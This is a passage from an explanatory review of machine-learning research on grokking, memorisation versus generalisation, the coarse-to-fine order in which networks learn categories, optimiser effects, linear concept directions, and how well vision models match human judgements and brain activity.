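The other main line of evidence comes from *grokking*, or sudden late generalisation. Researchers train a small network on a task such as adding two numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113) and withhold some of the possible sums from training. The network soon gets all its training sums right but nearly all the withheld sums wrong. Much later, after further training with no apparent improvement, it gets the withheld sums right as well.

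Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained this by comparing what the two solutions cost. Their networks minimised

L = L_fit + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where L_fit is the error on the training data, θ is the list of all weights, and α sets the strength of *weight decay*, the penalty on large weights. Giving more confident correct answers reduces L_fit but normally takes larger weights. A mechanism that produces the same confidence from smaller weights is more *efficient*, and training gradually shifts weight towards it. In grokking, the network learns the memorising mechanism first because it is quicker to learn, and the general one later replaces it because it is more efficient.

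The number of training examples, D, determines whether memorising or learning a general rule is more efficient, meaning that it reaches a given level of confidence with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues tested pure memorising by training networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. The weights these networks needed grew with D, while those of networks that had learned to add stayed the same size. The two mechanisms are equally efficient at a *critical dataset size*, D_crit. Below it, memorising is more efficient even in the long run.

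This led to two predictions of previously unreported behaviour. The first was that a network that had already learned to add should lose the ability if training continued on fewer than D_crit examples. It did, and test accuracy fell sharply from near-perfect to near zero around a particular dataset size, regardless of the strength of weight decay. The examples were still correct and none were new, so the network lost the ability purely because it had less data. The second prediction was that, close to D_crit, a network might end up with a mixture of both mechanisms. Out of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, at least six ended with middling test accuracy. The number is small, but such runs need the two mechanisms to be almost exactly equally efficient.

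Later work on similar tasks examined how the amount of data affects generalisation. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), the training steps needed to generalise fell from 3,500 to 500 as the dataset grew past the critical size, while the steps needed to memorise hardly changed. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) proves that for tasks like addition modulo M, which have M² possible examples, a number of examples proportional to M log M is enough to preserve the general features. The share of examples a network needs therefore shrinks as M grows.

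There are two reasons for caution in applying this to concepts such as "dog". Varma and colleagues point out that arithmetic has one efficient general solution and one inefficient memorised one, with nothing in between. A realistic task has many mechanisms that differ in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned, so they would not expect a single sharp threshold there. Their account also relies on weight decay, but grokking sometimes happens without it, so the account is at least incomplete.

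Enough data can stop a network from memorising cases, but the general solution it learns instead may be nothing like a human one. The networks that learn to add modulo 113 do it with trigonometric functions, which people don't use when they do it by hand.

### Capacity and speed

A network might generalise simply because it has run out of capacity to memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity by training language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, they memorised until they reached capacity, then stored less about individual passages as they learned reusable patterns. Double descent began when the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity.

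By this measure, current language models are trained on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of the size of that text. Text can be compressed, but not nearly that much. However, a bigger model can store more, so enlarging a model without adding data can encourage memorising. For image generators trained on CIFAR-10, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that larger models needed more training images before they switched from copying to generalising. This supports the idea that if overfitting causes confused concepts, a bigger model trained on the same data may not help.

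Yet running out of room cannot be the whole story. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small networks on division modulo a prime number and found that many generalised immediately, although they had enough capacity to memorise the entire training set. Song and Ye explain this as a race. They timed how long each network took to learn the division task and how long it took to memorise random labels containing the same amount of information. If f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels would fill, memorising took about

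12.07 × exp(11.1 f)

passes through the data. That is 37 passes if the labels would fill a tenth of the network and about 3,100 if they would fill half. Larger networks therefore memorise the same data much faster. Learning to divide also got faster with size, but less steeply, so small networks found the rule first, while large ones memorised first and found the rule afterwards. The size at which the two times were equal tracked the size at which delayed generalisation began, with a consistent offset.

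Their formulas also implied that for primes above about 168, where the training sets are larger, no network of any size would reliably memorise first. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried memorised first in all ten runs. This is fairly strong support for an extrapolation, but it comes from only one family of very small networks. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had reached a similar view using a different task. They argued that the parts of the network that memorise and those that generalise develop largely independently, and that their relative speeds determine the outcome.

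A general solution can also be temporary. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences of balls drawn from one of a fixed number of urns. To predict the next ball, a network can memorise what is in each urn and infer which urn the balls came from, or it can count the balls drawn so far, which also works for urns it has never seen. The networks memorised when there were few urns and counted when there were many. With an intermediate number, they counted at first and later switched to memorising, which is the reverse of grokking.

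The two cases are consistent if training trades accuracy off against complexity. In modular arithmetic, both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so the network eventually settles on the simpler one. With the urns, memorising is more complex but predicts the training urns better, and with enough training the better predictions outweigh the complexity. Adding urns delayed the switch to memorising more than proportionally. So when the data has limited diversity, longer training doesn't always help a network form general concepts.

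### More data of the same kind

In CoinRun, quantity and diversity increased together. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh separated them in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained image networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and controlled which combinations appeared in training. In the simplest set-up, each property had three values, and each value appeared in only one combination. For instance, everything red was square, everything blue was round and everything green was triangular. The pictures also varied in other ways, such as the object's position. Making the training set four times larger helped little, and accuracy still fell by 60–80% on new combinations.

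This failure was predictable because, as with the stars and moons, nothing in the training pictures distinguished "red" from "square". But the networks also did badly when the training data did contain the distinction. With six of the nine combinations in training, they were almost perfect on those six, but their accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78% when the digits appeared in colours they had not been paired with in training.

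More varied combinations did help. Uselis and colleagues used larger sets of values and increased the share of combinations in the training data, and the networks went through three phases:

- With up to about 10% of combinations, even a linear readout fitted afterwards on every combination recovered the properties less than 80% of the time, and the networks themselves did no better than chance on new combinations.
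- With 25–75%, a readout could recover the properties perfectly, but the networks were right about only 60–80% of new combinations.
- Above 75%, accuracy on new combinations passed 90% on most of the datasets, and the vector for a red square was close to the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square".

In the middle phase, a successful readout would suggest that the network has separate concepts of colour and shape, even though it cannot yet combine them reliably. New combinations are easy when the vectors for colour and shape add, because the difference between a red square and a red circle is then the same as between a blue square and a blue circle. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the vectors add exactly and are independent of each other, a readout needs only two combinations per value to get all the others right. CLIP and other large pretrained networks partly have this structure,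 which fits Zaazou and Thomas's finding that CLIP roughly adds its vectors for a bird and its background.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained networks on basic facts ("Ann's boss is Bo", "Bo was born in Rome") and on conclusions that combine two of them ("Ann's boss was born in Rome"). Suppose there are A basic facts and φ conclusions for each one. A network that memorises everything must store (1 + φ)A items. A network that has learned to combine facts needs at most two copies of each basic fact, one for each step, or 2A items. With φ = 9, memorising takes 10A items and combining takes at most 2A. Adding more people and places increases A but leaves this ratio unchanged, and in the experiments it didn't change how quickly the networks generalised relative to how quickly they memorised. Increasing φ made them generalise much sooner. But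 even after two million steps, they never learned to combine facts that had appeared only on their own in training.

Quantity still matters when the data already contains the right variation. In a synthetic test of whether an algorithm could pick out the right features, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that raising a measure of diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 improved accuracy from 0.20 to 1.0, while using ten times as many samples improved it from 0.70 to 1.0. The larger gain from diversity may reflect its lower starting accuracy, since both changes led to a perfect score.

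Features learned from diverse data can also deteriorate. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained language models on facts embedded in template text, using datasets of varying diversity. Models trained on diverse data learned to represent the fact separately from the template. When the researchers froze those features and retrained only the output layer on less diverse data, the models still performed perfectly, but performance dropped when they kept training the whole network on that data.

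## Why broad categories are learned before fine ones

Networks that form general features tend to form the coarse ones first. Partway through training, a network may separate animals from plants but still represent a robin and a canary almost identically. Psychologists have long argued that young children's concepts develop in this order too, a pattern called *progressive differentiation*. A network trained briefly or on little data may therefore learn broad human categories but lack the finer ones.

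The standard mathematical account comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They studied a *deep linear network*, which has a hidden layer between input and output and units that only pass on weighted sums. Such a network can compute only what a single layer of weights could, but it learns differently and is simple enough to solve exactly.

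### Strong and weak distinctions

In their smallest example, the network learns which properties belong to four living things:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A property common to all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

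The *singular value decomposition*, a standard operation, splits a table like this into *modes*. Each mode pairs a way of dividing up the items with the properties that vary with that division, and has a strength, s. This table has one mode for what all four items share, one for animals against plants, one for canary against salmon and one for oak against rose. Their strengths are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1. The animal–plant mode is stronger than the canary–salmon mode because it involves all four items and six of the seven properties, while the canary–salmon mode involves only two items and two properties.

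The same holds for larger hierarchies. Saxe and colleagues generated data by letting properties mutate at random down a branching tree, as in evolution, and showed that broader distinctions always had stronger modes than finer ones.

If the weights start out small, the network learns each mode almost independently of the others. Let a be the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far. It grows at the rate

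da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ,

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Growth is proportional to a because the signal has to pass through two layers of weights, and neither layer can improve much until the other carries some of the signal. Progress is therefore slow at first, then fast, and levels off as a approaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

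where a₀ is the starting value. A mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1), so strong modes get there sooner.

Suppose that a₀ is 0.01, that the distinction between plants and animals has strength 4, and that the distinction between robins and canaries has strength 1:

| Distinction | Strength | Time to half strength | Learned by t = τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant or animal | 4 | 0.75τ | 88% |
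| Robin or canary | 1 | 2.3τ | 7% |

Without a hidden layer, the network would close the same fraction of each mode's remaining gap in each unit of time. It would therefore have learned a little under two thirds of both distinctions by t = τ, rather than learning them in stages.

The hidden layer's representation changes with these curves, because an item's position along each mode is √a times a fixed coordinate. At t = τ, the gap between plants and animals has therefore reached 94% of its final size, while the gap between robins and canaries has reached only 26%.

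Between stages, the network makes errors that appear in none of its training examples. When it has learned the first two modes in the table but not the third, it gives the canary and the salmon the same score for flying, 0.5, which is the average for the two animals. Its error about the salmon therefore grows before it shrinks. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

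The stage of training also affects what a network infers from a single new fact. A network taught that a pine has some new property extends that property to other items in proportion to how similar their hidden-layer representations are to the pine's. Early in training, many items have similar representations to the pine, so the network generalises widely. Later, it generalises only to the pine's close relatives.

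### Strongest first, rather than broadest first

Learning broad categories first seems to conflict with the finding of Rosch and colleagues that children name things at the basic level ("dog") before the superordinate one ("animal"). Saxe and colleagues reply that naming tests involve older children, while the evidence for broad distinctions coming first is from infants who can't yet talk. They also show that a network can learn the basic level first if the data make it the strongest level. A level's strength depends on the similarity of items within its categories minus their similarity across categories. If birds and fish have many opposite properties, rather than merely different ones, the bird–fish distinction can be stronger than the animal–plant one, and the network learns it first.

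The theory predicts that networks learn the strongest statistical pattern first, which may not be a category people care about. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time. The strongest patterns in those images were colours, and the shapes of the digits appeared only in weaker ones. As with waterbirds on water, a shortcut can be the strongest pattern in the data.

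The exact solution assumes linear units, a low learning rate, and small, random starting weights. It also assumes that each item has its own separate input, so a robin's input is no more like a canary's than like an oak's. Photographs violate this last assumption, because pictures of robins and canaries have a lot in common before any learning. Pretrained networks don't start from small, random weights, and Saxe and colleagues note that learning can look very different in a network that already has substantial knowledge. Linearity seems to matter less for the order itself. In an earlier simulation, a nonlinear network learning about plants and animals went through the same stages, separating the two kingdoms first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items.

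### Rare and noisy distinctions

Rarer classes have weaker modes. Vasudeva and colleagues calculated the strengths for simple data in which each class has its own average input, and these averages are equal in size and don't overlap. The strength of a class's mode is then this size multiplied by the class's frequency, so a class half as common has a mode half as strong. In the earlier example, halving the strength of the robin–canary distinction would delay the halfway point from 2.3τ to 3.9τ. A network that stops training before then will treat the two birds as the same, even though its data contained the difference.

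Some categories are too weak for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category hidden among many irrelevant objects and properties, and defined its *coherence* as

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f).

Here Kₒ of the Nₒ objects belong to the category, and K_f of the N_f properties are typical of it. A member has each typical property with probability p, and q is the background probability of a property. If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category.

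The formula implies that the amount of data matters even when a category's share of it stays the same. If the first factor is 1, a category of 40 objects out of 1,000, with 40 typical properties out of 1,600, has a coherence of about 1.26, and the network can learn it. With 20 objects out of 500 and the same properties, the coherence falls to 0.89, and the network can no longer learn the category.

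Noise in the training data has a similar effect. In *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018), Lampinen and Ganguli trained linear networks on the outputs of a simpler "teacher" network with random noise added. When there are as many outputs as inputs, a distinction in the teacher leaves no trace in the training data unless its strength, s, exceeds the noise level, which they set to 1. Above that level, the overlap between the distinction as it appears in the data and the true one is 1 − 1/s², which is 0.75 for a strength of 2 and 0.94 for a strength of 4.

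Longer training can't recover a distinction that has left no trace in the data. It also leads the network to memorise errors, because the noise produces modes of its own and the network eventually learns those too. Stopping early avoids most of this, since the noise modes are weaker than the real modes that cleared the threshold. But a distinction that only just cleared the threshold is barely stronger than the noise, so a network that stops training early enough to avoid learning the noise will probably miss that distinction as well.

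Language models also tend to learn common things first. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that they learn frequent tokens (words or pieces of words) substantially earlier than rare ones. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), models learned tasks in order of their frequency in the data, and larger models learned rarer tasks. Models did worse when the same number of examples came in larger batches with longer gaps between them, so rare tasks may be harder to learn partly because models forget them between encounters.

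However, how often a concept's name appears in the training text is a poor guide to when a model will learn the concept. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) examined 1,270 measures of concepts such as "active voice" and found no correlation between the two. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns how strongly a concept's properties occur together. Those properties can occur together in text that never names the concept, as they do in most sentences written in the active voice.

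### The order in language models

A similar analysis applies when a model learns to predict the next word instead of a table of properties. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, start from a table of which words can follow which contexts, and subtract each context's average. In a small dataset of sentences like "The organism that grows roots is…", the strongest mode of the resulting table separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Under a squared-error loss, the model learns the stronger modes faster, as in the linear network.

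Some modes in the analysis don't correspond to anything a person could name. Human categories often matched a combination of several modes. "Mammal", for instance, combined one side of the first mode with one side of the second, and "feline" added a third. The analysis also treats each context's vector as freely adjustable, whereas a real model has to compute it from the words.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested whether a real language model, GPT-2 small, learns classes of verbs before it learns differences between individual verbs. Using 450 snapshots from its training, they compared its predictions after phrases such as "gave … to the", which usually leads to a recipient, and "went … to the", which usually leads to a place. Predictions for the two classes separated about 50 training steps before predictions for verbs within a class, such as "give" and "sell",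 began to differ. For a second pair of classes, with verbs like "speak" and "spray", differences between classes and within them appeared at the same time. Predictions for verbs within a class then kept diverging until the end of training.

Jian and Manning also built a baseline that counts which words occur with each verb. In this baseline, differences between individual verbs appeared first and the classes became clear only later, so the model's opposite order was not just a by-product of the text. This is good evidence that one small model learned classes before individual items, though it doesn't test a hierarchy with several levels.

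The stages may also be very close together. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked 35 categories of words in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and found that all of them became decodable between training steps 128 and 1,000, 19 of them first at step 256. Only four snapshots fell in that interval, too few to show much about the order in which the categories became decodable.

### A different optimiser can remove the order

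The staged order depends on gradient descent, the usual training algorithm. *Muon*, a newer method used for large models such as DeepSeek-V4, rescales each update to be equally large in every direction it affects. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed a simplified version of the method in a linear network. In this version, all the modes grow at the same speed, so the weak ones finish first because they have less growing to do. The time a mode needs is proportional to √s, so in the earlier example the network would finish learning the robin–canary distinction in half the time it needs for the plant–animal one.

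This can help or hurt. With the coloured digits, Vasudeva and colleagues found that networks trained with Muon did better on digits in unusual colours, especially early in training, because they began learning shape without learning colour first. Dragutinović and colleagues added a single pixel to each digit, whose position indicated the correct answer. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer, while those trained with Muon started using the pixel earlier and eventually relied on it more. When the pixel was bright enough, the networks trained by gradient descent were the ones that relied on it more. Gradient descent favours whichever feature is stronger, so it helps when that is the feature people want the network to use.

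Learning everything at once can also stop a network from learning what different tasks have in common. In another of their experiments, a linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, and the same simple rule connected every input to every output. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. The network trained with gradient descent learned the shared rule and got the other 35 right. The one trained with the simplified Muon learned the 14 pairings perfectly but did badly on the rest.

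### How a concept becomes a single direction

A network can separate two categories and still fail to apply the concept in new situations. For new combinations like those Uselis and colleagues tested, it helps if squares differ from circles in the same direction in every colour. If the directions for red and blue objects differ, a readout for shape fitted to red objects can fail on blue ones.

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out exactly how the two directions change during training in this setting, with two shapes and two colours. Let u_red be the average vector for red squares minus the average for red circles, and let u_blue be the same difference for blue objects. Their *abstraction score*, α, is the cosine similarity of u_red and u_blue. It is 1 if shape has the same direction in both colours, 0 if the directions are perpendicular and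 −1 if they are opposite.

If the data are roughly normally distributed, a shape readout fitted to red objects has an error rate on blue ones of about

Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ),

where σ is the spread of the blue objects along the readout's direction, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If ‖u_blue‖ is four times σ, the error is about 2% when α is 1, 9% when α is 2/3 and 50% when α is 0.

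Only two modes affect α. The shape mode separates squares from circles. The *interaction mode* puts red squares with blue circles and blue squares with red circles, so it pushes the two shape directions apart. If ν is the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the shape mode, then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

The inputs and the training targets each have their own value of ν. In a linear network with L hidden layers, the last hidden layer ends up with

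ν = ν_inputs^(1/(L+1)) × ν_targets^(L/(L+1)).

The inputs count once and the targets L times. If the inputs have no consistent shape direction (ν = 1, α = 0) but the targets have a fairly clean one (ν = 0.04, α = 0.92), α ends at 0.67 with one hidden layer, 0.84 with three and 0.90 with nine. Within a single network, early layers resemble the inputs and later layers resemble the targets. More layers raise α here only because the targets are cleaner than the inputs. If the inputs were cleaner, more layers would lower α.

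Labels that give shape and colour separately have no interaction between the two, so ν_targets is 0 and α ends at 1 regardless of the inputs. The targets in next-word prediction don't separate features this cleanly, so the structure of the inputs matters more.

The score α can be higher during training than at the end. When the shape mode is stronger overall, the network learns it first, so α rises towards 1, then falls to its final value as the network learns the interaction mode. The smaller the starting weights, the closer α gets to 1 and the longer it stays there. A network whose training is stopped early could therefore have a cleaner concept of shape than one trained to the end, even though it has learned fewer fine distinctions.

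### The effect of ReLU

Real networks are nonlinear, and the choice of nonlinearity affects the representations they learn. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, found that networks with the S-shaped tanh function tended to organise their representations like the targets, while networks with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, kept more of the structure of the inputs.

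Yang and colleagues explain this with a network that has one very wide hidden layer. With an S-shaped activation function similar to tanh, the final α stays close to the linear result. With ReLU, clean labels no longer guarantee a single direction. In a symmetrical version of the problem, α reaches 1 only if the shape mode in the inputs is at least as strong as the interaction mode. When the interaction mode is stronger, α falls, approaching −1 as that mode becomes dominant.

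Light and dark shapes on a grey background are one example of such inputs. Replacing a circle with a square brightens the corners if the shapes are light and darkens them if the shapes are dark, so the two shape directions are exactly opposite in raw pixels. With a variant called leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, α can still reach 1 when the interaction is stronger. If leaky ReLU halves negative numbers, the interaction can be up to nine times as strong as the shape mode.

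Nonlinearities also affect α as soon as they are applied. Yang and colleagues proved that, in their wide networks, applying ReLU or the S-shaped function to a layer's activity can't bring a positive α closer to 1 and generally lowers it. A readout should therefore transfer better if researchers fit it to the activity before the nonlinearity.

The exact solutions assume that the output weights are always the best possible ones for the current hidden layer, that all four combinations appear in equal numbers, and that shape, colour and their interaction vary along perpendicular directions. In real data, the numbers are often unequal. For example, ducks in forests are much rarer than ducks on ponds, and the theory doesn't cover what happens to the direction for "duck" in that case.

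Even so, several of the predictions held in small convolutional networks trained on pictures of coloured 3D shapes. α ended higher in deeper networks and was higher in later layers than in earlier ones, and larger starting weights lowered the peak. Yang and colleagues also tested two large pretrained models by removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the layer they measured. In DINOv3, an image model, this raised or preserved α for shape in every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a language model, they used 18 sets of word pairs that differ only in language, such as "man" and "hombre". α rose for all 18 sets, and readouts transferred at least as well for 17, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

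## What scale does to human similarity in vision models

More images, longer training and bigger networks bring an image network's representations closer to people's only up to a point, though one might expect the gains to continue if networks learn their strongest distinctions first and their weaker ones later. More images help a lot at first and then very little, and extra size helps less than extra images.

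### Better classifiers are not more like people

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compared a wide range of existing image networks with the THINGS odd-one-out judgements. For each set of three photographs, they found the two whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity and took the third as the network's choice. They put the best possible score at about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing.

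A network's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs barely correlated (0.099) with how often it agreed with people about the similarities between everyday objects. The format of the test doesn't explain the weak correlation, because ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with performance on a similar test that involved grouping CIFAR-100 photographs by their broad classes.

Existing networks differ in many ways at once, so Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared networks that differed in only one respect. Scores differed substantially between networks with the same architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) but different training objectives. They were similar across architectures trained with the same objective, even though ImageNet accuracy varied a lot. Within a family of networks, the number of weights made no visible difference to the scores.

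*Self-supervised* networks, which learn from images without labels, show one effect of the objective. Many learn to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same photograph, such as two crops. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 also learn to give different photographs dissimilar vectors. Three networks trained without that second requirement agreed with people less than these two did, although they were better at ImageNet.

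The results were similar for two smaller collections of judgements, in which people arranged 118 or 144 pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of the odd-one-out task.

The training data also mattered, most clearly after the researchers fitted a linear transformation of each network's vectors to some of the human judgements. Networks trained on captioned images, and one trained on about 3 billion labelled images, then scored 60–61.5% on objects left out of the fit, more than networks trained on ImageNet. However, scores were similar across captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that still larger collections would not close the gap to 67%.

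It's unclear what produced the gain over ImageNet. The captioned collections are hundreds of times larger than the standard ImageNet training set, but they are also more varied and come with sentences instead of class labels. Ecoset, another collection of natural photographs, was designed with human perception in mind, in the hope of producing more human-like networks than ImageNet, but networks trained on it agreed with people less than ImageNet-trained networks did.

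### Some concepts fit much better than others

A network that scores 60% overall could be moderately good at every concept, or very good at some and poor at others. To find out which, Muttenthaler and colleagues used a 45-dimension model of the human judgements, similar to the 66-dimension model described earlier. They kept only the sets of three objects for which this model predicted the human answer correctly, and sorted them by the dimension that best explained why people had paired two of the objects. For example, if people paired two objects because both were animals, that set counted towards an animal dimension.

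Networks generally did well on animals and food and badly on sports-related and royal objects. The training data made a large difference for some of these concepts. On the sports dimension, the networks trained on captions or on 3 billion labelled images did much better than all the others after the transformation was fitted. On one animal dimension, ImageNet networks did clearly worst even before fitting. But the ranking varied by concept, and before fitting, the networks trained on captions were among the worst at vehicles.

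Captions may help with sports because a ball and a racket share a use more than an appearance, but the experiment did not test this. The fit was also better for human dimensions that explain more of people's choices. For most networks, a linear readout accounted for over 70% of the variation in the most important dimensions.

These differences persist even on questions where the model predicted that people would answer very consistently. ImageNet networks still made a substantial number of errors on these questions, while the networks trained on captions or on the 3 billion labelled images made almost none, even without fitting. So more or better data can fix some clear failures to match human judgments, even if the average score soon stops rising.

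### Changing one factor at a time

Muttenthaler and colleagues used networks that other people had trained, so they had limited control over size and training data. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) instead trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch. DINOv3 is a self-supervised network, so it needs no labels and can learn from any kind of image.

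The researchers compared these networks with brain activity rather than with judgements. The fMRI data came from eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes, and the MEG data came from the four people in the THINGS collection. For each voxel, they fitted a linear readout that predicted its response from the network's activity. The *encoding score* is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new photographs, averaged over voxels.

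Four of the versions differed only in size:

| Version | Weights | Encoding score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The scores are low partly because they average over many voxels and are not corrected for noise in the recordings. The differences between versions are statistically reliable, but the gains shrink from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002, even though each step roughly quadruples the number of weights. Giant has about 50 times as many weights as Small but scores only about 11% higher.

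Training had a much larger effect than size. In a separate analysis of a version with 7 billion weights, the average encoding score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards. This is lower than Giant's score, but the two scores come from different training runs and analyses, so the difference isn't good evidence that the match gets worse beyond a billion weights.

Increasing network size improved the match to brain responses most in prefrontal areas, at the front of the brain. In V1 and V2, the first areas of the cortex to process what the eyes see, only the smallest versions differed significantly from each other. Apparently, a small network can match early vision about as well as a larger one of the same kind, while extra capacity continues to improve the match to the more abstract responses further forward.

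This doesn't seriously conflict with the finding that size made no difference to odd-one-out judgements. An effect of a few thousandths would be too small to detect among networks from different sources with different objectives. The outcomes also differ, since a network can predict prefrontal activity better without changing which of three objects it represents as the odd one out.

### The kind of image

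The same experiment gives some of the clearest evidence that the content of images matters separately from their number. Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the Large version for the same length of time, each on 10 million images. One learned from ordinary photographs (public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet), another from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells.

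All three copies became more brain-like during training, including the one trained on microscope images of cells, which play no part in the normal development of human visual cortex. Raugel and colleagues suggest that different kinds of image share enough low-level statistics to produce a partial match with early visual areas. But the copy trained on ordinary photographs ended with a significantly higher encoding score than the other two, with an advantage in most of the brain areas they examined, including V1.

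There are two possible explanations for this advantage. The networks trained on satellite and cell images may have learned features that are less like those in the brain, or they may have learned features that suit their own images but work badly on the test photographs, which were unlike anything they had been trained on. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it tested every network on the everyday scenes and objects that the people in the scanner had seen. Either way, the result is a disadvantage for a system that has to recognise human categories in everyday photographs.

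Satellite images differ from Instagram photographs in content, viewpoint and scale, and probably in how much they vary. So the comparison shows that 10 million images of one kind aren't equivalent to 10 million of another, but it doesn't show which property of ordinary photographs is responsible.

### Early visual areas first

Raugel and colleagues also tracked when the match with the brain developed. They used the encoding score and two measures of whether the network's layers follow the same order as processing in the brain:

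- The *temporal score* is high if early layers best match the brain's early responses to a picture and late layers its later ones.
- The *spatial score* is high if early layers best predict areas near V1 and late layers best predict areas further away.

For each measure, Raugel and colleagues calculated a *half-time*, the point in training at which the measure reached half its final value. The temporal score reached this point after 0.7% of training, the encoding score after 2% and the spatial score after 4%. The temporal and spatial scores started negative because the deepest layers of the untrained network best predicted fast, low-level responses. The researchers had not expected the three measures to develop at different times and left the reason as an open question.

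The match with brain areas V1 and V2 developed first, and the match with prefrontal areas developed last. An area's half-time correlated at 0.91 with its distance from V1. In the MEG data, the match with responses in the first 200 milliseconds developed before the match with responses more than 1.5 seconds after the picture appeared.

In these models, the features that match early vision develop before the more abstract ones that match the front of the brain. Saxe and colleagues' theory concerns a different order, the one in which networks learn strong and weak distinctions between categories. Both orders imply that a network with little training can resemble people in some respects and not others, but we can't tell from a high match with V1 whether the network distinguishes animals from plants.

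The areas that the network matched last are also those that grow most between infancy and adulthood, with a correlation of 0.88 between growth and half-time. They also have less myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, and respond more slowly. These properties tend to vary together from the back of the brain to the front, so they aren't independent evidence that networks and children learn to see in the same order. The recordings also came only from adults.

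About a quarter of the gain in encoding score came in the first 2% of training, another case of diminishing returns. But longer training isn't the same as more data, because a network can see the same images repeatedly. The results also come from a single family of self-supervised networks. To find out how the match depends on the number of different images, researchers need many networks trained on image collections of different sizes.

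### Where the curve flattens

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, did this with more than 600 networks. The networks came from six architecture families, had about 150,000 to 304 million weights, and had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet or Ecoset. Their training sets ranged from 565 to 1.4 million images.

The researchers compared each network with eight sets of brain recordings. Three came from electrodes in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, and five came from people, using fMRI, MEG or EEG (which measures electrical activity at the scalp). As in the DINOv3 experiment, they fitted linear readouts and correlated the predictions with actual responses to new images. They then adjusted the correlations for noise in the recordings, so a score of 1 means the readout predicts the responses as well as that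 noise allows.

The scores followed a curve of the form

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α),

where S is the score and X is the number of training images, the number of weights or the amount of computation. The other four quantities are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. E is the plateau that the score approaches as X grows. A and α determine how far below the plateau the score is and how quickly it catches up. The term 10^λ keeps the curve nearly flat while X is much smaller than 10^λ, and makes little difference once X is much larger.

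When X is large, multiplying it by 10 multiplies the remaining gap by 10^(−α). If α is 0.3, for example, the gap halves each time. With an invented plateau of 0.55 and a gap of 0.2 at 10,000 images, this gives:

| Training images | Gap to the plateau | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.350 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.450 |
| 1 million | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 10 million | 0.025 | 0.525 |

The last step in the table takes 9 million extra images and gains a quarter as much as the first, which takes 90,000.

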